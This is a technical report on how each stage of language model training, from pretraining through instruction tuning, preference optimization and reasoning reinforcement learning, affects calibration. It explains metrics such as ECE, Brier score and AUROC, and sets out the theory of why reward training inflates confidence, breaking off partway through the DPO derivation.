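# Calibration across the stages of language model training

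## What calibration is and how a language model is trained

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Users cannot judge how far to trust an answer from the model's accuracy alone. If two models are both right 90% of the time but one has low confidence in most of its errors, users of that model know which answers to check. Developers train a model in several stages, each with its own data and objective, and this report examines whether each stage makes the model's confidence more or less trustworthy.

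### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the stages of training because its developers published the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of crawled web text, academic papers and other sources. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it depends on how much probability the model gave the right token, not just on whether that token was its top guess. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

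Olmo 3 then goes through two shorter stages with the same objective. The first, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second extends the model to long documents, which produces the base model. Its developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so a recent base model is no longer trained only on raw web text.

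Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example prompts paired with responses that people or other models wrote. Training still penalizes the model for giving low probability to each next token, now in the response, so the model improves its score by imitating that response.

Preference optimization uses judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods favor correct responses only as far as the judges notice correctness and prefer it.

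Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) trains a model on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward if it is correct. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at each problem and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The basic reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

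Distillation trains a student model to resemble a teacher model, using the teacher's text outputs or its token probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training an existing Qwen model on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. Distillation has no fixed place in the order of training stages and can replace one or more of the other post-training stages.

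Post-training, which is everything after the base model, is comparatively quick. It took about nine of the roughly 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The order of the stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, lists Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, while Olmo 3 went through DPO first. One Olmo 3 variant goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. An "effect of DPO" is therefore the effect of adding DPO to whatever training came before it. Measuring that effect requires stage checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each stage. Few developers release them, but they are available for the Olmo models, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage of a 16-billion-parameter model.

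### Three kinds of confidence

Written as a condition, calibration means that for every confidence level p,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model with a constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated if it is right 70% of the time, even though nobody can tell beforehand which answers are right. To test calibration, a researcher needs a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Benchmarks supply the marks, and the confidence can come from three places.

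Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. In that setting, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated, given the right question format. For open-ended questions in the same paper, the model proposed an answer and then evaluated the probability that the answer was true, called P(True).

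Sampling-based confidence is the share of repeated samples that give answers with the same meaning. Samples are compared by meaning because the same answer can be worded in different ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of the capital of France, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer. They sample many responses, have another model reduce each to a short answer, and take the share of the most common one. This takes a lot of compute with a reasoning model, because every sample is a complete reasoning trace with an answer at the end (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

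Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's output, and it is the only kind of confidence ordinary users see. For example, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose from ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

These three measures of confidence can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model assigns probability 0.40 to the reply "Canberra", 0.20 to "It's Canberra", 0.10 to "The capital is Canberra", and 0.30 to replies that name Sydney. The token-probability confidence of the reply "Canberra" is 40%. Over many samples, 70% of the replies name Canberra in some wording, so the sampling-based confidence is 70%. When the user also asks how confident the model is, it writes 95%. Suppose the model produces similar figures on other such questions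 and gets 70% of them right. Then its token-probability confidence is too low, its sampling-based confidence is calibrated, and its stated confidence is too high.

Stated confidence and token-probability confidence differ about as much in real models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy.

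Even one kind of confidence can vary widely depending on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and measured its token probabilities after different prompts. Mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models looked underconfident in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction. A terse answer may look improbable after a bare question because the question invites full sentences. Comparing a base model with its post-trained successor requires choosing a prompt for each, and that choice alone could produce a difference this large.

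A model's stated confidence also varies with how it is elicited. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a percentage, to choose one of five verbal labels, and to decide whether to answer or pass. The three measures barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). Under the known scoring rule for the pass decision, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more.

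A different weakness of agreement among samples is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers per trivia question from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. All three matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These counts, from 99 questions per model, show that the problem occurs but are too small to establish how often.

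### Scoring calibration

The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c of each answer and its outcome y, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

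$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. Some training methods use it as a reward for this reason.

In one example, ten answers have three levels of confidence. With ten equal-width bins, a common choice, each level falls into its own bin.

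| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.16. The squared errors add up to 1.28, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.128.

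A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies above it (underconfidence) and the points for 0.7 and 0.2 lie below it (overconfidence). OpenAI used such diagrams to show GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that the curve doesn't show how many answers each point represents.

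Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is distinct from calibration. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in four, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, a model with confidence 0.52 in every right answer and 0.51 in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is badly calibrated.

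### Why no single number is enough

Replace the model in the example with one that reports 60%, its average accuracy, for every answer. Its ECE is zero, which beats 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The Brier score does register the loss, rising from 0.128 to 0.24. An old result from weather forecasting explains how, by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

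$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability averages the squares of the gaps used in ECE. Resolution measures how much the bins' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty is a(1 − a) for a model with accuracy a. For the original ten answers, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.028 − 0.140 + 0.240 = 0.128. The constant model has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its total is 0.240.

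Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On the 842 questions for which they had every measure, stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten samples, 0.033 against 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The stated scores clustered near the models' average accuracy of 28%. They also seem to have been recalibrated, so their low ECE is not evidence that the percentages these models produce unaided are well calibrated. But in Meyer and colleagues' small test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94 for the two models against 0.77 and 0.79.

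Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between training stages. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that reports the same confidence q for everything. If its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q|. A model that always reports 90% has an ECE of 0.30 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.10 when it is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score also falls, from 0.33 to 0.17, although its confidence has not changed. A training stage that makes a model more accurate can thus improve its ECE without making it any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

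Yang and colleagues' remedy is to compare models at equal accuracy, for instance by reweighting answers. To bring a model from 80% accuracy down to 60%, each right answer gets weight 0.75 and each wrong one weight 2. When models stated their confidence, this reversed the ECE ranking of small and large models in as many as 53% of comparisons. But a perfectly calibrated model that reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.20 after this reweighting. The adjusted score compares how two models assign confidence to their right and wrong answers, and no longer measures calibration in the ordinary sense. It seems safer to report plain ECE alongside accuracy and AUROC. Sometimes these are enough to rule out higher accuracy as the explanation for a lower ECE. In one of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart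 (57% against 64%) but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, through the uncertainty term. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Llama 3 answered four-option questions in Chinese with 23.1% accuracy and 23.2% average confidence. That accuracy is worse than guessing, but uniformly low confidence in mostly wrong answers produces a good Brier score. The paper advises against interpreting calibration scores when accuracy is at or below chance.

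ECE also depends on how answers are binned. Sorting the ten answers above into two equal bins instead of ten lowers the ECE from 0.16 to 0.08, because the underconfident group at 0.9 partly cancels the overconfident group at 0.7. Stated confidence is especially sensitive to binning because it clusters at a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the exam benchmark MMLU shifted by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Large differences in calibration usually persist when the number of bins changes, but small ones may not. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, calibration stayed far worse in non-English languages than in English at every bin count from 5 to 25. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, among image classifiers, whether more accurate models appeared better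 or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins.

Small samples push ECE upwards. A bin's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus noise, and ECE takes absolute values, so noise in either direction counts as error, as *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) explains. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the gap between confidence and measured accuracy in that bin will average about 0.11. With a thousand answers, it will average about 0.01. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time, and found that the usual estimate of its error was systematically large. They recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, which reduce the bias.

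Finally, automatic scoring can mark correct answers wrong, which makes a model look overconfident. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that had been scored as an error, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

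## Theory: why learning to predict text should produce calibration

Pretraining scores a language model on the probability it gives each next token, not on its confidence in an answer as a whole. Even so, researchers often find that base models are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this is because a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss with a simple correction, and a long pretraining run should already have found any correction that simple. They build on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which made the argument for models that predict a yes-or-no label.

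### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a base model has 70% sampling-based confidence in its top answer to each of many questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Being right here means that the text following the question gives the same answer. The model could take probability away from every wording of its top answer, so that their total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and give it to everything else, which rises from 0.3 to 0.4. On the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, the penalty goes up by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40% it goes down by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change is

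$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023.$$

The correction lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per question, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The reduction doesn't depend on how the answer is worded, because the correction multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by one factor and the probability of every other reply by another. A loss computed only from tokens can therefore still favor calibration in meaning.

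The saving shrinks quickly as the gap narrows. If the model is 70% confident and right 69% of the time, a perfect correction saves only 0.00024 nats, about a hundredth as much. The argument is therefore stronger against large calibration errors than against small ones.

### Calibration and local loss optimality

Błasiok and colleagues begin with a simple equivalence. Let f(x) be the probability a model reports for case x, y the outcome, and ℓ a strictly proper loss, meaning that only the true probability minimizes its expected value. Let κ be any rule that replaces each reported probability with another, such as "whenever the model reports 0.7, report 0.6 instead". The model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers its expected loss:

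$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa.$$

If a model is calibrated, the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases where the model assigns it a probability of 0.7, and no other number would give a lower expected loss on those cases. Replacing each probability from an uncalibrated model with the frequency observed at that level lowers the loss.

This property is called local loss optimality because it compares the model only with corrected versions of itself. It is a weak condition, since even the earlier model that reported 60% for every answer satisfies it.

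Nakkiran and colleagues carry the equivalence over to free-form answers. For a question x, let c(x) be the total probability of all replies that give the model's top answer. A correction τ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level, and reweights the probability p(z | x) of each reply z accordingly:

$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x) \times \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c(x))} & \text{if } z \text{ gives the top answer,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

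Their theorem states that the following two conditions are equivalent, where y is the text that actually follows the question:

$$P(\text{top answer right} \mid c(x) = c) = c \;\text{ for every } c$$

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\ln p_\tau(y \mid x)] \;\text{ for every } \tau$$

A little calculus shows why. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be its accuracy on them. A correction of size t changes the average loss by

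$$\ln(1 - c + c\,e^{t}) - a\,t.$$

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy. The curve is convex, so making no correction is best exactly when the gap is zero. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the slope is 0.1 and the minimum is at t = −0.44, where the loss is lower than at t = 0 by the same 0.023 nats.

Real models are at best close to optimal, so the approximate version matters more. For yes-or-no predictions scored by cross-entropy (the loss used in pretraining), Błasiok and colleagues prove that

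$$2\,(\text{calibration error})^2 \le \text{available saving} \le 4\,(\text{calibration error}).$$

The calibration error here is a measure related to ECE that doesn't use bins. Its bound depends on the largest reduction in loss that any correction from a family of smooth corrections could achieve. If that reduction is at most 0.02 nats after training, the calibration error is at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires the possible reduction to be at most 0.0002 nats.

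### The theorem and the assumption

The equivalence is a theorem that holds for any model, however it was made, so it doesn't show that pretraining produces a locally optimal one. Nakkiran and colleagues get there by assuming that a base model has already learned every correction that is easy for it to learn.

Minimizing a proper loss doesn't by itself guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple model whose predicted probability follows a fixed S-shaped curve. In their data, the outcome is always 0 when x is below −1, always 1 when x is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between. The best S-curve rises steadily through the middle region, where the true probability is 0.5 throughout, so its predictions there are wrong. Logistic regression could instead predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that would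 give a higher loss. The miscalibration remains because logistic regression can't apply a further correction to its own output.

A deep network can compute such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues reason that if a simple correction would noticeably improve a leading model, either training would have found it or the developers would have added a layer and retrained. They call the version of this idea that relies on the training algorithm "informal and speculative".

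A related theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives partial support. If a model has a large calibration error that a network with k nodes can correct, attaching that network produces a slightly bigger one with a noticeably lower loss. But the lowest achievable loss never rises with network size and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can gain much from k extra nodes. At every other size, a network close to the best for its size must already be nearly calibrated. The guarantee is loose, since it allows up to 100,200 exceptional sizes for correctors of 1,000 nodes and an error of at most 0.1. It also applies only to networks close to the best for their size, which training may not find.

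The assumption has to hold for loss on new text as well as on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated despite being trained on a proper loss. Developers fitted those classifiers to small datasets so closely that the training loss no longer tracked the loss on new images. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text about once. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

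The weakest step in the argument is applying a result about pretraining as a whole to one kind of question. The theorem requires the model to be locally optimal on the questions used to test calibration, while pretraining minimizes the average loss over all the training text. Trivia questions make up a tiny part of that text, so saving 0.023 nats on each would barely change the average. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data, and that the model can recognize which kind of question it faces and correct its predictions for each kind separately.

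Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to reach a weaker conclusion. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often the model generates them with how often they occur in the training data. The difference equals the slope of the loss when those texts' probabilities are scaled up or down, so training should make it small. This comparison checks only one threshold, and a model that gives every text the same probability passes.

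Their paper also shows that calibration doesn't prevent errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model that is calibrated in this sense should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that the model could use to infer them, and to match the training text it has to produce dates rather than always reply "I don't know".

### Predicting the answer before writing it

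A correction to whole answers is only easy to learn if the model can carry it out one token at a time. Take the question about Australia's capital again, with 70% of the probability on replies that name Canberra, and suppose that the model's top answer is right on only 60% of such questions. Suppose also that the replies naming Sydney split into 0.20 for "Sydney" and 0.10 for "The capital is Sydney". Nakkiran and colleagues derive the factor by which the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token, before rescaling the results to add up to 1:

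$$1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g.$$

Here g is the chance that the reply gives the top answer if it continues with that token. With t = −0.44, the first word changes as follows.

| First word | Probability | Chance of naming Canberra (g) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| It's | 0.20 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.171 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.219 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |

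"The" doesn't name a city, but the right adjustment depends on which city a reply beginning with "The" is likely to name. After "The capital is", the model must adjust again, lowering the probability of "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.39. Replies that name Canberra then have a total probability of 0.60.

The model therefore needs to predict its own answer, both before it starts writing and after each word, but it doesn't need to know the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these predictions are available, a small circuit added to the model can compute any correction in the family. The proof doesn't show that training would learn this circuit. For experiments, they simplify the condition: a base model should be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

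### Three predictions and the experiments

The theory leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated in meaning, since they can usually predict what kind of answer they will give.
- Training on other objectives, such as RLHF, DPO or reasoning RL, can break this calibration, because the link between calibration and optimality depends on a proper loss. DPO, for instance, rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses.
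- Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break it too. On a hard mathematics problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has done the work.

Only the first prediction could clearly be proved wrong. The other two are that calibration is no longer guaranteed, which leaves open whether a model will become overconfident or underconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in over 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the paper's text calls the Gemma models "Gemini"). The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level problems), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples, which showed the model whether to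 answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics questions only, after reasoning.

For each question, the researchers measured sampling-based confidence from 50 samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They graded only the most common answer and measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

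Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. On the competition problems, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Since these models were trained only to predict text, their calibration is good evidence for the first prediction.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Some of the largest errors, about 0.95, came from the post-trained versions of the same three Qwen3 models when they were asked for a bare answer to the competition problems. An error that large requires nearly all the samples to agree on an answer that is almost always wrong. A formatting problem, such as every reply starting with the same non-answer, seems a more likely cause than real overconfidence.

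A more informative comparison of the stages covers three related models: Mistral-7B, the same model after SFT, and the same model after SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT keeps the proper loss and DPO does not, but the evidence comes from a single lineage with one training recipe. In the abstract of the later conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration, which is a broader claim than this comparison supports.

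Base models became underconfident on both mathematics datasets when they reasoned before answering. For the three Qwen3 base models, the calibration error on competition problems rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. The cause is clearest on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is right nearly every time. The underconfidence is in the most common answer, not in a single reply, because a user who saw only one of those samples would still get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

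This case also shows how much the theory depends on corrections being easy. Raising confidence from 60% to nearly 100% on questions where the top answer is always right would reduce the loss by ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats per question. That is more than twenty times the reduction in the 70% example, yet the models had not made the correction. According to the theory, they couldn't, because they would have had to steer the first words of their reasoning towards an answer they had not yet worked out.

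Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems.

Using accuracy as a stand-in for scale, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Anthropic's 2022 study and others had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The theory doesn't include model size, although a very small model might be unable to predict its own answers. Researchers also can't tell when calibration appears during pretraining by comparing finished models. They need checkpoints from during training, such as those of the Pythia models.

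Any failure could be explained after the fact by saying that the missing correction was hard to learn, so the researchers measured ease of learning separately. They trained Qwen2.5 base models to predict their own final answers from the question alone, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In the chain-of-thought version, the model had to give the answer it would have reached by reasoning, but without writing out the reasoning. The training data contained only the models' own answers, right or wrong, so this test can predict calibration without an answer key.

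The probe covered five model sizes and three response styles on GSM8K, or 15 combinations. The original model was well calibrated in the combinations where the added weights could predict its answers closely, and only in those. Most of the poorly predicted cases involved chain-of-thought, so some other effect of reasoning could explain much of the correlation. The 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences is the most useful case because it did no reasoning, yet its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor, as the theory predicts.

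### Limits of the argument

The theory concerns sampling-based confidence in the top answer. It doesn't imply that the probabilities of all the other candidate answers are calibrated, because a model would have to learn too many corrections for that. It also doesn't cover stated confidence. When a base model writes "I'm 90% sure", it is continuing text as its training data suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether such statements can become calibrated without special training.

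Long outputs are a further difficulty. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether the uncertainty of a model's own generations matches its loss on real text. Earlier work found that the two match at first, but that uncertainty rises as the model keeps writing, because errors accumulate. Low loss on real text doesn't prevent this, since during pretraining the model always continues text that someone else wrote. The same drift might also make long chains of reasoning vary more. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the evidence for calibration in meaning comes from short, single-step answers.

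The argument also implies that a model will be calibrated to its training text, which may be wrong. If most texts repeat a misconception, a model that learns them well will be confident in that misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The same limit applies to instruction tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that SFT naturally promotes calibration because it uses the same loss as pretraining, provided the training data represents the task. That condition often fails. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions it already answers correctly 95% of the time, but users ask harder ones that it gets right 60% of the time. The loss rewards 95% confidence on the training questions. If the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, it will also be 95% confident on the harder ones, which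 is 35 points too high. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which fine-tuning data that matched what a model already knew tended to make it overconfident, while new knowledge helped its calibration.

Base models can also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort users' requests by purpose, with no solved examples in the prompt, and measured the token-probability confidence of their answers. The Llama-3.1-8B base model had an ECE of 0.396. Instruction tuning improved calibration in three of eight model pairs and worsened it in five; for Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced the ECE from 0.220 to 0.085. A base model may have seen little text in the format of this task, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues' prompts included five examples of the format. The theory doesn't imply that a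 base model is calibrated on such a task, so there may be no calibration for instruction tuning to remove.

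## Theory: why training on rewards can distort confidence

The argument from the pretraining loss implies that training on rewards removes the guarantee of calibration, but not whether confidence will rise or fall. The mathematics of reward training implies that when the reward is correctness, the model tends to give the answers that are right most often a probability well above how often they are right.

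### The optimum of reward maximization

RLHF usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective for a given prompt as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here π₀(y) is the old model's probability of response y, π(y) is the new model's, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

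To find the optimum, define a distribution that multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward, with a constant Z that makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective, as a short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) does in effect, leaves

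$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy π, and the second is best when π equals π\*. So the optimal policy π\* is the old policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The result is a distribution over what to write, but its probabilities need not match how often each answer is true. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They note that this throws away the model's uncertainty estimates.

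### A model that learns nothing and becomes surer

Suppose that on every question of some kind a model gives its top answer with probability 0.7 and an alternative with probability 0.3, and that these answers are right 70% and 30% of the time. The model is calibrated. Training now gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell these questions apart, it has to treat them all alike, so only the average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 matter. With β = 0.1, the new probability of the top answer is

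$$\frac{0.7\,e^{0.7/0.1}}{0.7\,e^{0.7/0.1} + 0.3\,e^{0.3/0.1}} \approx 0.992.$$

The model has gained no new information and its top answer is still right 70% of the time, but its sampling-based confidence in that answer is now 99%.

This change raises the average reward. A single sampled reply used to be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and is now right almost 70% of the time, because the model rarely gives the worse answer. The penalty offsets only 0.03 of the 0.12 gain. But the model is now much worse at the pretraining objective, with its loss on these questions rising from 0.61 to 1.46 nats.

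Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a value below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers. If the reward were the logarithm of the old probability, reward training would be exactly equivalent to sampling the old model at temperature β/(1 + β). For a calibrated model, a correctness reward also rises with the old probability, though not logarithmically. The table applies the formula to three calibrated models with two answers each.

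| Old confidence and accuracy | New confidence, β = 1 | New confidence, β = 0.1 | Temperature with the same effect as β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 77% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 78% | 99.2% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 95% | 99.996% | 0.22 |

Unlike a change of temperature, a reward can also add new information. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time but that answer is right only 30% of the time, the same training with β = 0.1 cuts the probability of giving it to 4%. The model now prefers the better answer, but has 96% confidence in it when it is right only 70% of the time.

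### The margin in DPO

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They then replace each reward with β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. The Z terms cancel in the difference, which leaves a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, it is

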